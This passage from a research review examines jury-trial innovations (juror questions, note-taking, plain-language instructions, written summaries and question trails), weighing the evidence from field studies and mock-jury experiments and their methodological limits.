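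Judges allowed questions in 38 of the 50 trials, and jurors submitted some in 31 of those, with an average of 18 per trial. Most jurors (83%) said that being able to ask questions had helped their understanding, and 77% of judges and 65% of lawyers thought that jurors' understanding had increased. Lawyers who had lost their case were nearly as positive, though there were only 19 of them. The main complaint was that questions made trials less efficient, a view held by 23% of judges and 28% of lawyers.

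In the Seventh Circuit, 81% of jurors said that the right to ask questions had helped their satisfaction with the trial. But in Heuer and Penrod's experiments, jurors who had that right were no more satisfied than jurors who did not. Both results can be true, because most jurors enjoy their service whatever the procedure, and a juror who is asked whether a welcome feature contributed to a good experience will tend to say yes. The 83% who credited questions with improving their understanding were responding to the same kind of survey item, so both percentages are weak evidence that the procedure helped. In the DNA experiment, jurors also rated questions favourably, although questions had not raised their test scores.

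Another problem is that judges who had allowed a procedure rated it much more highly than those who had not. In trials without juror questions, only 14% of judges thought that questions would have improved jurors' understanding. Where judges had allowed questions, 73% reported an improvement, according to the project's data tables, which differ slightly from its summary. The gap was wider for interim statements. Over 85% of the judges who had allowed them saw a gain in understanding, while under 10% of the other judges expected one. Trying the procedures may have changed sceptical judges' minds, and the project's organizers quote two judges who vowed never again to run a civil jury trial without juror questions. But judges may equally have chosen procedures they already believed in. Only random assignment could have separated these explanations.

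The project's most useful finding was that jurors seem to need reminding that they can ask questions. In the first phase, Diamond and colleagues report, judges in 27 trials told jurors at the outset that they could submit questions. In 20 of the trials, the judge repeated the offer after at least one witness, and jurors submitted questions in all 20. In the other seven, the judge never mentioned it again, and no juror asked anything. Only 38% of the jurors in those seven trials reported afterwards that they had been free to ask, against 99% of the jurors whose judges had repeated the offer. Judges chose how often to mention it, so other differences between their courtrooms may have played a part, but such a clear split is hard to explain without the reminders.

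This may also bear on the earlier experiments. Heuer and Penrod gave judges an instruction to read to jurors before the trial. If some judges never mentioned it again, some jurors who were allowed to ask questions would not have known it, and the experiments would have understated the effect questions can have. Jurors in the Seventh Circuit submitted several times as many questions per trial as Heuer and Penrod's jurors did, though trial length may account for some of the difference.

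The wording of the instruction probably matters too. For the second phase, the organizers added to the instruction that jurors rarely have more than a few questions for one witness, and asked them to phrase questions neutrally. The share of judges who thought jurors asked too many questions fell from 35% to 10%, while the share who thought they asked too few stayed at 10%. The second phase had so few trials that chance could account for much of this drop.

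#### Early instructions and interim statements

In 34 of the trials, the judge explained the substance of the law before the lawyers' opening statements, including what the plaintiff had to prove and what defences applied. The judge still gave the usual final instructions at the end. Judges in 29 of these trials thought the early instructions had helped jurors understand the case, and over 80% of jurors and about 70% of lawyers agreed. Several jurors asked for a better definition of "preponderance of the evidence" (the rule that a plaintiff must show a claim to be more likely true than not), and one would have liked to see the verdict form at the beginning. These requests are more informative than the approval ratings because they show what was still unclear after the judge's explanation. Susman and Jolly note in *An Empirical Study on Jury Trial Innovations* (2017) that some judges resist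 early instructions because a party may drop a claim during the trial, and the jury will then have heard law it doesn't need. A later section covers a randomized test of early instructions in Wisconsin trials.

Interim statements are short speeches that lawyers make during the trial, before or after a witness testifies, to explain the purpose of the testimony. The Seventh Circuit Bar Association cites a libel trial against CBS that lasted 62 days. Each side had two hours for interim statements, to use as it liked, and each spoke more than 40 times, for about two and a half minutes on average. A juror may easily forget why a witness matters in a trial that long. The Seventh Circuit judges allowed these statements in 17 trials, with a time limit for each side and no right of reply.

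Over 80% of the jurors in those trials called the interim statements helpful, and the organizers strongly recommend them for trials of more than a week. Jurors' ratings were more moderate on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, averaging 4.7 for understanding the evidence, 4.7 for recalling it in deliberation and 5.0 for staying focused. Unlike a juror's question, an interim statement lets the lawyer choose what to explain, and a lawyer has no reason to clear up a confusion that helps the client.

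### What jurors asked in 50 Arizona trials

The Arizona recordings include the jurors' actual questions, the testimony that prompted them, and what jurors later said about them in private, which a questionnaire could not provide. Most of the trials were ordinary, with 26 of the 50 concerning car accidents and only four concerning medical malpractice. The 50 may not be typical, because lawyers or their clients refused to take part in most of the eligible trials. A later section describes how the researchers filmed and assigned the trials.

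Jurors asked at least one question in 48 of the trials and submitted a median of 10. Diamond and colleagues classed 28% of the questions as requests for definitions or background facts. The largest group, 42%, were what they call cross-checking, in which jurors looked for an independent way to tell whether a witness's account was right. For example, jurors asked whether an X-ray showed an injury that a doctor said she could feel, how much a falling machine weighed, and whether a plaintiff wore his brace at work as well as at home. About 17% of the questions concerned witnesses' motives or character.

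Jurors' questions also closely followed the legal dispute. In injury cases where the parties contested everything, half of the questions were about whether someone had been careless. When the defendant had admitted carelessness but denied causing harm, the questions shifted to the cause and extent of the injury. In the few trials where only the amount of money was in dispute, 88% of the questions were about that. Jurors did this with little or no instruction on the specific law of the case, presumably because the lawyers' opening statements and the testimony had shown them what was in dispute.

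Some confusion remained. After one judge told the jury that the defendant had conceded negligence, a juror wrote, "How can you be negligent and not be at fault?" In law, a defendant can be negligent but not at fault if the careless act caused no injury. The judge replied that jurors with questions about the definitions might get more information later in the trial, and nobody asked again. An early explanation of the law might have answered the question.

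Jurors rarely used their questions to argue. Diamond and colleagues classed 69 of the 829 questions (8.3%) as attempts to prove a point, such as asking a plaintiff why he had waited until the next day to see a doctor if the blow was so hard. Thirty trials had no such questions, and one had ten, of which a single juror probably wrote eight. This is better evidence of whether jurors stayed neutral than the ratings in the field experiments, because the researchers read the questions themselves, and two readers of a sample agreed 92% of the time on which ones were argumentative. The method would miss a juror who took sides but worded the questions politely.

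Experts gave live testimony in 43 of the trials, and jurors submitted 257 questions to them. Courts have long feared that jurors will be so impressed by an expert's qualifications that they accept the conclusions without examining the reasoning. Psychologists call relying on a shortcut such as the speaker's prestige peripheral processing, as opposed to central processing, in which people examine the argument. If jurors were comparing the experts' credentials and little else, their questions should have been about credentials.

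Only 15 of the 257 questions (5.8%) concerned credentials or experience. Many were about other possible causes of the plaintiff's injury, and one juror in a malpractice case asked why these were less plausible than the cause the expert had identified. Another juror asked an engineer how he could be sure that a man's shoulder had struck part of a car without knowing the man's weight or how he was sitting. Diamond and colleagues conclude that the questions fit central processing better than peripheral processing.

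The jurors who wrote these questions were plainly thinking about the substance. But experts normally begin their testimony by describing their training and experience, so a juror who was swayed by credentials would have had no need to ask about them. Jurors also asked no questions of just over half of the experts, whom they may have understood perfectly, found unimportant, or simply deferred to. In the Seventh Circuit trials, 44% of the jurors never submitted a question, and the other jurors' questions cannot show how the silent ones were dealing with the evidence.

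The Arizona trials can't show whether the answers improved anyone's understanding. All 50 allowed questions, so there are no juries without questions to compare them with, and nobody tested what jurors knew. A question shows that a juror had noticed a gap, but not that the expert's reply filled it or that the rest of the jury followed the reply. In one trial a juror asked an expert whether his tests could reveal how old an injury was, and he said that they could not. The jurors later discussed how old the injury was likely to be, without mentioning his answer.

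The recordings of deliberations are little help in measuring how much the answers influenced jurors. Jurors explicitly mentioned only 11% of their questions while deliberating, and mentioned unanswered questions just as often as answered ones. These mentions understate the influence of the answers, because a juror can use a fact without recalling who asked for it. In a malpractice case, for example, the plaintiff blamed his doctor's treatment for nerve damage that had left him partly paralysed. A juror asked how soon paralysis would follow such damage, and the defence's expert said it would be immediate. The jurors discussed the timing three times, decided that the symptoms would have appeared at once if the doctor had been responsible, and found for the defence.

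The answer seems to have affected the verdict, and the jury reasoned sensibly from it. But it came from an expert whom one side had hired. His answer kept the jurors from making a mistake if he was right, but led them to the wrong conclusion if he was wrong or had oversimplified, and they would have felt better informed either way.

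## Does taking notes help jurors remember and understand?

Mock jurors who take notes in laboratory studies have usually remembered more than those who don't. Heuer and Penrod found no improvement in recall in real trials, but recall was hard to test there.

*The Impact of Prior Trial Experience on Mock Jurors' Note Taking* (2019) describes psychologists' two explanations for this gain. One is the encoding effect, in which writing makes jurors process the testimony more deeply, for example by summarizing it or connecting it to what an earlier witness said. The other is the external storage effect, in which jurors benefit from looking things up in their notes later. The difference matters in court because judges sometimes take jurors' notes away before deliberation, which would do little harm if the whole benefit came from encoding.

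### Separating the two effects

An experiment needs three groups of jurors to separate the effect of writing notes from the effect of having them to consult: one that takes no notes, one that takes notes but must give them up before the memory test, and one that keeps its notes. If the second group scores higher than the first, writing notes helps by itself. If the third group scores higher than the second, having the notes to consult helps further.

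ForsterLee, Horowitz and Bourgeois (1994), in *Effects of Notetaking on Verdicts and Evidence Processing in a Civil Trial*, randomly assigned 192 people to take notes or not and played them a two-hour audiotape of a lawsuit against a chemical company over toxic injuries. Jurors who took notes recalled more, and having the notes in front of them during the test made no difference.

Thorley, Baxter and Lorek (2016), in *The impact of note taking style and note availability at retrieval*, repeated the comparison with two kinds of notes. Their 130 participants, mostly students, watched a 30-minute video of a real American murder trial. The prosecution said Daniel Bias had shot his wife, and the defence said she had accidentally shot herself as he tried to take the gun from her. Some participants took notes on blank paper, as jurors normally do. Others used a trial-ordered notebook, which has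 a headed section for each witness and separate spaces for prosecution and defence questions. Everyone then wrote down what they could remember, and the researchers checked it against a list of 210 pieces of information from the trial.

| Group | Share of the information in the notes | Share recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No notes | None | 7% |
| Blank paper, taken away before the test | 14% | 11% |
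| Blank paper, kept | 16% | 12% |
| Notebook, taken away before the test | 26% | 12% |
| Notebook, kept | 26% | 18% |

All four groups of note-takers recalled significantly more than the jurors without notes, including the two groups that could not consult their notes. This supports the encoding effect, though the researchers gave each group its own day of the week instead of assigning jurors to groups individually. Keeping the notes made no real difference to jurors with blank paper, but it raised recall among jurors with notebooks from about 25 pieces of information to 38. Thorley and colleagues suggest that the notebooks helped at this stage because they contained more information and their headings prompted jurors' memories.

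The result for blank paper is odd, because jurors who kept their notes had 16% of the information in front of them but recalled only 12%. They may not have reread their notes. Lorek, Centifanti and colleagues (2019) ran three more experiments with the same murder trial in *The impact of individual differences on jurors' note taking during trials*, and the first had a similar result. Jurors who kept their notes recalled 20.7 pieces of information and those who did not keep them recalled 19.5, although the average note-taker had written down about 29. The researchers did not check whether anyone had looked at the notes. They also report no benefit from keeping notes in the third experiment, but the figures must be wrong, because they give an average recall of about 26 pieces for each group and 24 for the two groups combined. The 26 matches the amount that jurors had written in their notes.

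Thorley (2016), in *Note Taking and Note Reviewing Enhance Jurors' Recall of Trial Information*, tested whether rereading notes helps. Of 144 adults who watched the murder trial, 108 took notes. A third of the note-takers then reread their notes for ten minutes, a third went over the trial in their heads, and a third did an unrelated task. Taking notes improved recall even without rereading, and rereading improved it further. Notes therefore do help as a record to consult, at least when jurors have time set aside to reread them. In the University of Liverpool's *Taking notes boosts memory of jurors, new study finds*, Thorley recommends that courts give jurors time to review their notes before they reach a verdict, which he says courts do not typically do.

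### Remembering details and understanding the evidence

Most of these tests measured recall, and many of the questions concerned small details. For example, in *Assisting Jurors*, Hope, Eales and Mirashi (2014), who designed the trial-ordered notebook, asked when the suspect had left his girlfriend's house. Jurors who used the notebook answered such questions more completely than jurors who used blank paper, though no more accurately. They also reported more of the relevant legal information correctly. A juror could do well on these measures without being able to say what the evidence proved.

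Notes didn't improve jurors' ability to recognize facts from the trial. Thorley and colleagues gave their 130 jurors 24 statements to mark true or false, including one about whether the gun was a .357 Magnum or a .357 Colt. Jurors in every group recognized about 79% of the true statements and wrongly accepted over 20% of the false ones. Thorley and colleagues think reading a statement jogs the memory so well that notes add little. The high scores show that jurors without notes had retained far more than the 7% they recalled. Jurors estimated that they remembered 69% of the trial, and the estimate was about the same with and without notes.

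In these experiments, then, notes mainly helped jurors recall more facts unprompted. This is useful because a jury can only discuss a fact if somebody raises it, but it does not show that note-takers are better at judging whether a fact someone else has raised is correct. Groups may do better at this than individuals, perhaps because jurors can use one another's notes to fill gaps. In Horowitz and Forsterlee (2001), *The effects of note-taking and trial transcript access on mock jury decisions*, whole juries watched a complex trial with several plaintiffs. Thorley and colleagues report that the groups of five or six who took notes were more accurate on a true-or-false test than groups without notes.

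The 1994 toxic injury experiment came closer to measuring comprehension. The note-takers recalled more, and they also distinguished between plaintiffs by how severe their injuries were. Jurors need to do this when several people sue together, because the court expects them to decide each claim separately. *Misinformation encountered during a simulated jury deliberation can distort jurors' memory* (Thorley, Beaton and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment, published by Joseph Fitzgerald in 2000, in which some jurors mixed up the plaintiffs' injuries. Four plaintiffs in a mock trial blamed a chemical company for polluting their drinking water, and some jurors remembered all four as having developed cancer, although only one had. Notes had limited effects in that experiment, for younger and older jurors alike.

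The older experiments on note-taking mostly used technical trials, and the newer ones mostly used an ordinary murder trial. In 1994, David Rosenhan and two colleagues showed 144 students a 75-minute video of a complicated fraud case. Half of the students took notes and kept them for the test. Thorley and colleagues cite this experiment, and a 1997 one by ForsterLee and Horowitz on a complex trial, as evidence that note-takers recall more. The experiments by Thorley, Lorek and their colleagues all used the Bias murder trial, though one added a civil trial over a car accident. The murder trial includes some forensic testimony, such as whether the lack of gunshot residue in the wife's hair meant anything after the coroner had rinsed it, but jurors can follow this without much science.

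The Scottish Government's *Methods of conveying information to jurors*, a review of field and mock jury research, lists note-taking among the most effective ways to improve jurors' memory and understanding. Laboratory evidence that it improves memory is strong, but there is much less evidence that it improves understanding.

### Who gains from notes, and does it affect the verdict?

Notes might help some jurors much more than others. In three experiments, with 141, 85 and 134 people, Lorek and colleagues first tested participants on skills that could matter for note-taking, such as handwriting speed, measured by how many letters of the alphabet a person could write in 45 seconds. They also asked a separate group of 33 people which evidence was most likely to sway a juror, which produced a list of 16 key pieces. Half pointed to guilt, such as the fact that the wife was right-handed but the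 bullet had entered the left side of her head, and half pointed away from it, such as her earlier threats to kill herself.

Jurors who wrote faster noted more of the key evidence, and jurors who noted more of it recalled more of it. Jurors with better short-term memory (how long a list of letters they could repeat) or better sustained attention (how well they followed a dull ten-minute recording) also noted and recalled more. But the differences were small. A typical difference in handwriting speed, about 17 letters, was associated with recalling an extra third of a piece of key evidence out of 16, through fuller notes. The equivalent figures were about 0.3 of a piece for attention and 0.2 for short-term memory. Most participants were students, so differences in a real jury may be larger.

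Practice made little difference to recall. In *The Impact of Prior Trial Experience*, 60 first-year students judged two trials a week apart, the Bias case and the car accident, and half saw them in the opposite order. They noted about 41 pieces of information in the first session and 48 in the second, but recalled 35 and 37, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Within each session, jurors with fuller notes did recall more, but this may be because more attentive jurors both write more and remember more. The memory benefit of writing notes (the encoding effect) does not seem to grow in proportion to the number of words written.

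Lorek and colleagues also found that what jurors recalled was related to how they voted. In the third experiment, each extra piece of incriminating evidence a juror recalled multiplied the odds of a guilty verdict by 1.55, and each extra piece favoring the defendant multiplied them by 0.62. By these figures, a juror with a 50% chance of convicting would have about a 61% chance after recalling one more incriminating fact. The second experiment produced larger effects. The article gives the same figures for the first experiment as for the second, but they fit a sample of 85 people, not 141, so the first experiment's result is unknown. In the car accident trial, recalling incriminating evidence was also related to the verdict, but recalling evidence for the defendant was not significantly related to it.

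The jurors in these experiments gave their verdicts before they took the recall test, so the results don't establish that better memory changes verdicts, though Lorek and colleagues lean toward that conclusion. A juror who had just voted guilty might find the incriminating facts easier to remember, or might write them down on the test to justify the vote. In either case, the verdict would have affected the recall results. A better test would vary how memorable a piece of evidence was and see whether verdicts changed.

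Taking notes did not reliably change verdicts in any of the experiments. In Lorek and colleagues' second experiment, 65% of note-takers and 67% of the others voted guilty. Notes could still be useful, because helping jurors remember both sides' evidence equally well might not change the overall conviction rate.

### Do notes distract or mislead jurors?

Taking notes doesn't seem to distract jurors enough to hurt their recall. In both the two-hour toxic injury trial and the murder trial, jurors who took notes and then lost them recalled more than jurors who had only listened. Lorek and colleagues also measured how much a second task slowed people's reactions. People who were slowed more noted about as much key evidence as the others. The article reports no link between slowing and recall either, although one of its tables marks a weak link as significant. Students are used to writing while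 they listen, so an older juror who hasn't taken notes since school might find it harder. A memory test would also miss some kinds of distraction, such as failing to see a witness hesitate.

The objection that skilled note-takers will dominate deliberation is harder to test in these experiments because most participants never deliberated. In the studies that did use groups, either everyone had taken notes or nobody had. Thorley and colleagues warn that jurors with notes, especially notebook users, may have an advantage over the others. The differences between fast and slow writers were small, which suggests that the advantage would be modest. This fits with Heuer and Penrod's study of real trials, which found no sign of domination.

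Jurors' notes contained few errors, although critics also worry that notes will carry mistakes into the jury room. In the experiment with 130 jurors, 93% to 97% of the information in the notes was correct, and in the one by Hope and colleagues, 98% or 99% was. The larger weakness is that the notes are incomplete. Jurors who used blank paper left out about 85% of the information in a half-hour trial.

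Thorley, Beaton and colleagues' experiment shows why these omissions matter. They had 124 psychology students watch the Bias trial, half of them with notes they could consult throughout. The students then read what they believed was part of a real deliberation by six earlier jurors. One version of the transcript contained 24 balanced statements about the evidence. The other added six false ones that favoured the prosecution, including a juror's claim that a witness had described Bias as bad-tempered. No juror in the transcript challenged them. The students gave a verdict, then said whether each item on a list had come up in the trial.

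Students who had read the false statements attributed 31% of them to the trial, compared with 13% for students who had not. Among students who had read the statements, notes did not reduce the figure, which was 31% both with and without notes. Each group had only about 30 students, so the margin of error on that comparison is about 13 percentage points, and the study could have missed a small benefit.

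Thorley and colleagues suggest that students who met an unfamiliar claim assumed they had failed to write it down. This was sensible, because the average student's notes contained about five of the 12 true trial facts on the list of items. A student who rejected everything missing from the notes would have rejected about seven true facts along with the false ones. Jurors can use notes to confirm what they wrote down, but they would need a full record, such as a transcript, to show that a witness never said something.

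The students who attributed the most false statements to the trial were also the most likely to vote guilty. But around 42% of students voted guilty whether or not they had read the false statements, which suggests that the statements didn't push many of them towards conviction. Students who already believed Bias was guilty may instead have found it easier to accept that a witness had called him bad-tempered. The experiment is good evidence that another juror's mistake can get into a juror's memory of the trial, but weak evidence that it changes the verdict.

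In a live deliberation, another juror might have the relevant testimony in their notes and correct the mistake. But the studies that Thorley and colleagues cite found that jurors rarely correct false statements during deliberation, and nobody has tested whether jurors who pool their notes do so more often.

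## Do plainer instructions help jurors understand the law?

Jurors can take notes on the judge's instructions, but the notes help little if jurors don't understand the instructions. Until 2003, California had an official instruction on witnesses' memories that read: "Failure of recollection is common. Innocent misrecollection is not uncommon." Randall (2019), who studies how people process language, uses it to show how a judge's instructions sound to jurors, and adds that such sentences are hardest for jurors who have less education or whose first language is not English. *Tackling Legalese* (2014) compares it with the version California adopted when it rewrote its civil instructions in 2003: "People often forget things or make mistakes in what they remember."

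| Old wording | New wording | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Failure of recollection" | "People often forget things" | A verb with a subject replaces an abstract noun |
| "misrecollection" | "make mistakes in what they remember" | Ordinary words replace a rare one |
| "not uncommon" | "often" | One positive word replaces two negatives |
| "Innocent" | No equivalent | Jurors have to infer from "mistakes" that the witness is not lying |

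The last change has a small drawback. The old instruction stated that a witness can be wrong without being dishonest, and the new one only implies it.

Other instructions are hard because of their grammar. One standard California text warned jurors never to "speculate to be true any insinuation suggested by a question asked a witness." It puts one passive clause inside another, and the reader has to supply the missing words ("that is suggested", "that someone asked"). A plainer version might be: "A lawyer's question may hint at something. You must not assume that it is true."

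Judges prefer language that higher courts have already approved, as Severance and Loftus (1982) explain in *Improving the Ability of Jurors to Comprehend and Apply Criminal Jury Instructions*. A higher court may overturn a verdict if the judge misstated the law, and lawyers have won appeals over small changes in wording. Many states wrote pattern instructions, standard texts that any judge can use, but took much of the language from statutes and earlier judgments. Washington State's definition of "knowledge" contained so many alternatives that removing every "or" would have required 24 separate versions. One Oregon judge told Severance of hoping, in vain, to see "a light go on in the jurors' eyes."

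### The first experiments

In 1976, Strawn and Buchanan showed a random sample of Florida jurors a 25-minute video of standard criminal instructions, then gave them a test of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. These jurors did better than a similar group who had not seen the video, but they still got 27% of the questions wrong. On four of the nine topics, including the meaning of "reasonable doubt", they did no better than the jurors who had heard no instructions. The overall score also overstates their understanding, since guessing alone would get about half of the true-or-false questions right.

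In 1977, Elwork, Sales and Alfini rewrote Michigan's jury instructions on negligence (legal carelessness) in plainer language. They replaced "violated" with "broke" and "disregard" with "ignore", simplified the grammar and put the ideas in a logical order. Some people then watched a judge give the standard version, some watched the rewritten version and others received no instructions. In one of the experiments, the instructions came as part of a whole trial. People who heard the standard version understood no more than people who received no instructions, while those who heard the rewritten version understood significantly more. However, Severance and Loftus point out that the rewriting did not make people better at applying the law to the facts of the case.

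A juror may be able to define negligence as failing to take reasonable care and still be unsure whether a driver with worn tyres was negligent for doing 50 miles an hour in the rain. Clearer wording may not help much with that judgment. Jurors may also have already had a workable idea of carelessness, and would have decided the case the same way whatever the judge told them. If so, rewriting instructions would help more with unfamiliar legal ideas.

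Charrow and Charrow (1979) played California civil instructions to volunteers, asked them to explain each one in their own words, and used their errors to identify the features that caused trouble. They then made nine kinds of change, including those in the table, limiting lists to two items where possible, and numbering the main points. The rewritten instructions substantially improved the volunteers' explanations. But the volunteers never saw a trial, so the experiment could not show whether they would have used the law correctly. Some of the improvement may also have come from plain sentences being easier to repeat.

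Neither team formally checked that the new wording still stated the law correctly. Severance and Loftus tried to address both problems. They collected the questions that deliberating criminal juries had sent to judges over one year and picked topics that had evidently confused jurors, such as reasonable doubt, criminal intent and how jurors may use a defendant's earlier convictions. They then took legal advice on the rewriting and tested it with videotaped trial material. People who heard the new instructions understood more than people who heard the standard ones or none. *Toward Criminal Jury Instructions that Jurors Can Understand* (Severance, Greene and Loftus, 1984), which covered later work with college students, reported that judges rated the new versions positively. It also argued that juries could both understand and apply them. The early experiments therefore consistently found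 that rewriting improves understanding, but their results conflict on whether it helps jurors apply the instructions.

Many later studies have replicated the finding on understanding. *Real Jurors' Understanding of the Law in Real Cases* lists many in which jurors understood the standard instructions poorly, often no better than chance. The Scottish Government review, by the legal scholars James Chalmers and Fiona Leverick, found a vast body of evidence that simplifying instructions can improve comprehension. Almost all of it comes from the United States, where instructions tend to be relatively complex, so a court whose judges already speak fairly plainly should expect a smaller gain.

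### Simpler words and simpler ideas

Simpler words can still leave a legal idea unexplained. Charrow and Charrow changed "negligence must be imputed to the plaintiff" to "negligence would transfer to the plaintiff". The second version is easier to read, but jurors still have to understand that the law can hold one person responsible for somebody else's carelessness, and "transfer" doesn't explain why or when.

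Baguley, McKimmie and Masser (2017) tried to find out whether hard words or hard ideas matter more. According to Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions*, they analyzed 121 instructions from 75 published studies with 12,184 participants. They rated each instruction on the difficulty of its language, the difficulty of its legal concepts, its length, the share of it that was background rather than key principles, and whether jurors received it in writing. Most earlier experiments had changed several of these features at once. For example, adding an example to explain a concept also makes the instruction longer.

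Baguley and colleagues used verdicts to measure whether jurors had applied an instruction. Instructions on the insanity defence mostly describe grounds for acquittal, and instructions defining murder mostly describe grounds for conviction, so jurors who followed them should have leaned towards the matching verdict. They did so when the concepts were simpler and when there was less background material around the key principles. Simpler language, shorter instructions and written copies made no such difference. The researchers conclude that poor comprehension comes mainly from difficult legal concepts, not difficult language.

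The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the size of the sample suggests. The 121 instructions came from different experiments about different cases, so nobody had randomly assigned simple and hard concepts to the same trial. The analysis can also misclassify verdicts. A juror who fully understands that murder requires intent may acquit because the prosecution hasn't proved it, but the analysis would count this as ignoring an instruction that points towards conviction. The analysis also didn't use scores from comprehension tests, so its finding that plainer language didn't shift verdicts is compatible with the experiments in which plainer language raised those scores. Together, these results suggest that rewording helps jurors state the law more than it helps them apply it.

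The analysis also found that shorter instructions were associated with harsher verdicts, whatever the instructions were about. Baguley and colleagues suggest that jurors who have less to consider may feel less doubt. The pattern could be due to chance or to differences between the cases, but a court that cuts its instructions to a page should want to know about it, because defendants would be harmed if the effect is real.

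Some instructions fail because jurors don't register them, even if the wording is clear. *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* (2024) tested a judge's warning about false claims that other jurors may make during deliberation, and found that it had no effect on mock jurors' memory errors or decisions. When participants summarized the judge's instructions in their own words, only 6.5% mentioned the warning. A quarter did not remember receiving it even when asked directly.

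### Written copies and summaries

A written copy of the instructions should help jurors who forget them, since they can reread it while they deliberate. According to a 1979 survey that Severance and Loftus cite, seven American states prohibited giving criminal jurors a written copy, twelve required it, and most others left the choice to the judge. One argument against copies was that they would give the more literate jurors too much influence, though nobody had tested this.

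Cheryl Thomas of University College London tested a one-page summary of a judge's directions with real jurors in England. According to Counsel's *The right direction*, 243 jurors on 23 juries at Winchester Crown Court watched the same recorded mock trial, in which the defendant claimed self-defence. The judge told them to decide whether the defendant believed that he needed to defend himself and whether he used reasonable force. Some jurors also received the summary. The jurors later had to pick out these two questions from a list of plausible alternatives. Solicitors Journal's *Young people the best at understanding judges* gives the results, except the share of jurors with the summary who found only one question, which is calculated by subtraction.

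| Questions identified | Spoken directions only | Spoken directions and summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 31% | 48% |
| One | 48% | 36% |
| Neither | 21% | 16% |

The summary seems to have helped mainly jurors who already knew half of the answer. The share who missed both questions fell by only five points, and over half of the jurors with a summary still missed at least one. The 17-point gain is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger. If half of the juries had the summary, and jurors on the same jury were as alike as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.1, the margin of error would be about 17 points. The test also covered only which questions the jurors had to answer, so a juror could get full marks and still misjudge what counts as reasonable force.

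In Randall's experiments in the United States, comprehension also improved when she removed passives and legal jargon from instructions, and when participants read the text while they listened to it. The Economist's *Too often juries comprise 12 confused men (and women)* (2018) reports that the written version helped even more than the plain English did. The gains from plain English were modest among students but much larger among people recruited online, who were more like an ordinary jury pool. Since 72% of the participants in Baguley and colleagues' analysis were students, that analysis may understate how much plainer language would help real jurors. *Reading or Listening Between the Lines* (Grixoni and Demir, 2025) compared reading with listening and also reported benefits from presenting instructions in more than one form.

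Baguley and colleagues found no benefit from written copies, and they offer a plausible reason for the difference: jurors may not read the copy thoroughly. Jurors can ignore a ten-page handout, whereas participants who read along with a recording have to look at the words. The outcomes also differed, since Randall measured comprehension and Baguley and colleagues measured verdicts. Jurors overwhelmingly favour written directions, according to REF's *Influencing law, policy and practice in jury trials*, an account of Thomas's work prepared for Britain's national assessment of university research. As with notes and questions, this preference does not show that jurors learn from written directions.

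### Question trails

A question trail goes further than rewording. The judge turns the law into a series of written questions about the facts, in a logical order, and the answers lead the jury to its verdict. Lawyers also call it a decision tree, a route to verdict or a fact-based direction. For a simple case of assault in which Smith claims self-defence, a trail might look like this:

1. Are you sure that Smith deliberately hit Jones? If not, find him not guilty. If so, go to question 2.
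2. Are you sure that Smith did not believe he needed to defend himself? If so, find him guilty. If not, go to question 3.
3. Are you sure that Smith used more force than was reasonable? If so, find him guilty. If not, find him not guilty.

Jurors who follow these steps apply the burden of proof and the law of self-defence without having to define either. The words "are you sure" put the burden on the prosecution each time, and the questions are ordered so that jurors apply the law by answering them in turn. The trail reduces the number of concepts a juror must hold in mind, and Baguley and colleagues' results support this kind of simplification. They cite their results as strong support for such aids, but they had excluded instructions in the form of flow charts, so that support is inferred from other kinds of instruction.

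Spivak, Ogloff and Clough (2019), in *Asking the Right Questions*, tested question trails with 1,007 adults called for jury service in Victoria, Australia. Participants received standard instructions, plain-language instructions, a checklist of legal points or a question trail. Spivak (2017), in the doctoral thesis behind the article, also titled *Asking the right questions*, reports that groups of 10 to 12 people sat through a realistic one-day trial and deliberated. They took tests before the trial, before deliberation and, where time allowed, after it.

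Before deliberation, people with any of the three improved versions explained the law in their own words better than people with standard instructions. This is good evidence that plain language helps outside the United States too. On true-or-false questions about applying the law, people with the question trail did better than all the other groups. On multiple-choice questions about the same skill, no version was significantly better than another. The plain-language group therefore understood the law better without a matching gain on the multiple-choice test of applying it, the same gap that Elwork and colleagues had found more than thirty years earlier.

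After deliberation, people with the question trail scored higher on the multiple-choice questions. But Spivak could test only a limited number of participants at that stage, all from sessions that had time left. Groups that finished early may have found the case easier or argued less, and the type of instruction may have affected how quickly they finished. The result is encouraging, but the test before deliberation is the fairer comparison.

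New Zealand judges began using question trails before there was much research on them. Victoria University of Wellington's *Verdict on jury reforms* reports that a handful of judges gave them in the late 1990s, when a research team recommended them because jurors had responded well, and that a district court trial without one would now be rare. *The Impact of Fact‐Based Instructions on Juror Application of the Law* (Spivak, Ogloff and colleagues, 2020) compared 287 jurors from 45 real trials in New Zealand with 176 jurors from 41 Australian trials that had used standard instructions. The jurors had to recognize legal concepts, explain them in their own words, and apply them to short scenarios with a clear legal answer.

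The New Zealand jurors were significantly better at applying the law, but no better at recognizing or explaining it. This reverses the 1977 pattern, in which rewriting the instructions improved understanding but not application. The difference makes sense because a question trail gives jurors steps to follow, and they may be able to follow those steps in a new case without being able to explain the rule behind them. Since a jury's job is to decide the case, better application is more useful than better understanding.

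The researchers compared two countries and did not assign instructions at random, which weakens the comparison. They adjusted for the length of the trial, the length and readability of the instructions, and the jurors' education, but New Zealand's judges may also explain the law better for other reasons. On average, about six of the usual twelve jurors per trial took part in New Zealand and about four in Australia. The volunteers may have been more attentive than the other jurors, and by different amounts in the two countries.

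Trood, Spivak and Ogloff found that judges and juries in the same trials agreed on the verdict no more often when jurors had question trails. With only 86 trials, the study could have missed a gain of well over 10 percentage points. Jurors with question trails rated their understanding of the judge more highly. Agreement was more common where jurors gave higher ratings, but that could be because clear-cut cases lead to both.

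Some lawyers worry that a question trail limits the jury's freedom to deliberate. Comiskey's *Tempest in a Teapot* (2016) takes up this objection, and its title suggests that she thinks it overblown. The worry has some basis, because a jury that answers "yes" at each step has little room left for mercy, and the judge who writes the questions decides which facts matter. But a jury that misunderstands the law when it reaches its verdict is not free in any sense worth protecting. The better safeguard is to let both sides' lawyers object to the wording of the trail before the jury sees it.

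In *The Judge as Cartographer and Guide*, Clough, Spivak and colleagues (2018) favour the question trail because they consider the gains from earlier changes to instructions modest. The question trail has the best evidence that it can help jurors apply the law better, but that evidence comes from only one mock trial with mixed results and one comparison of two countries.

### What this means for technical evidence

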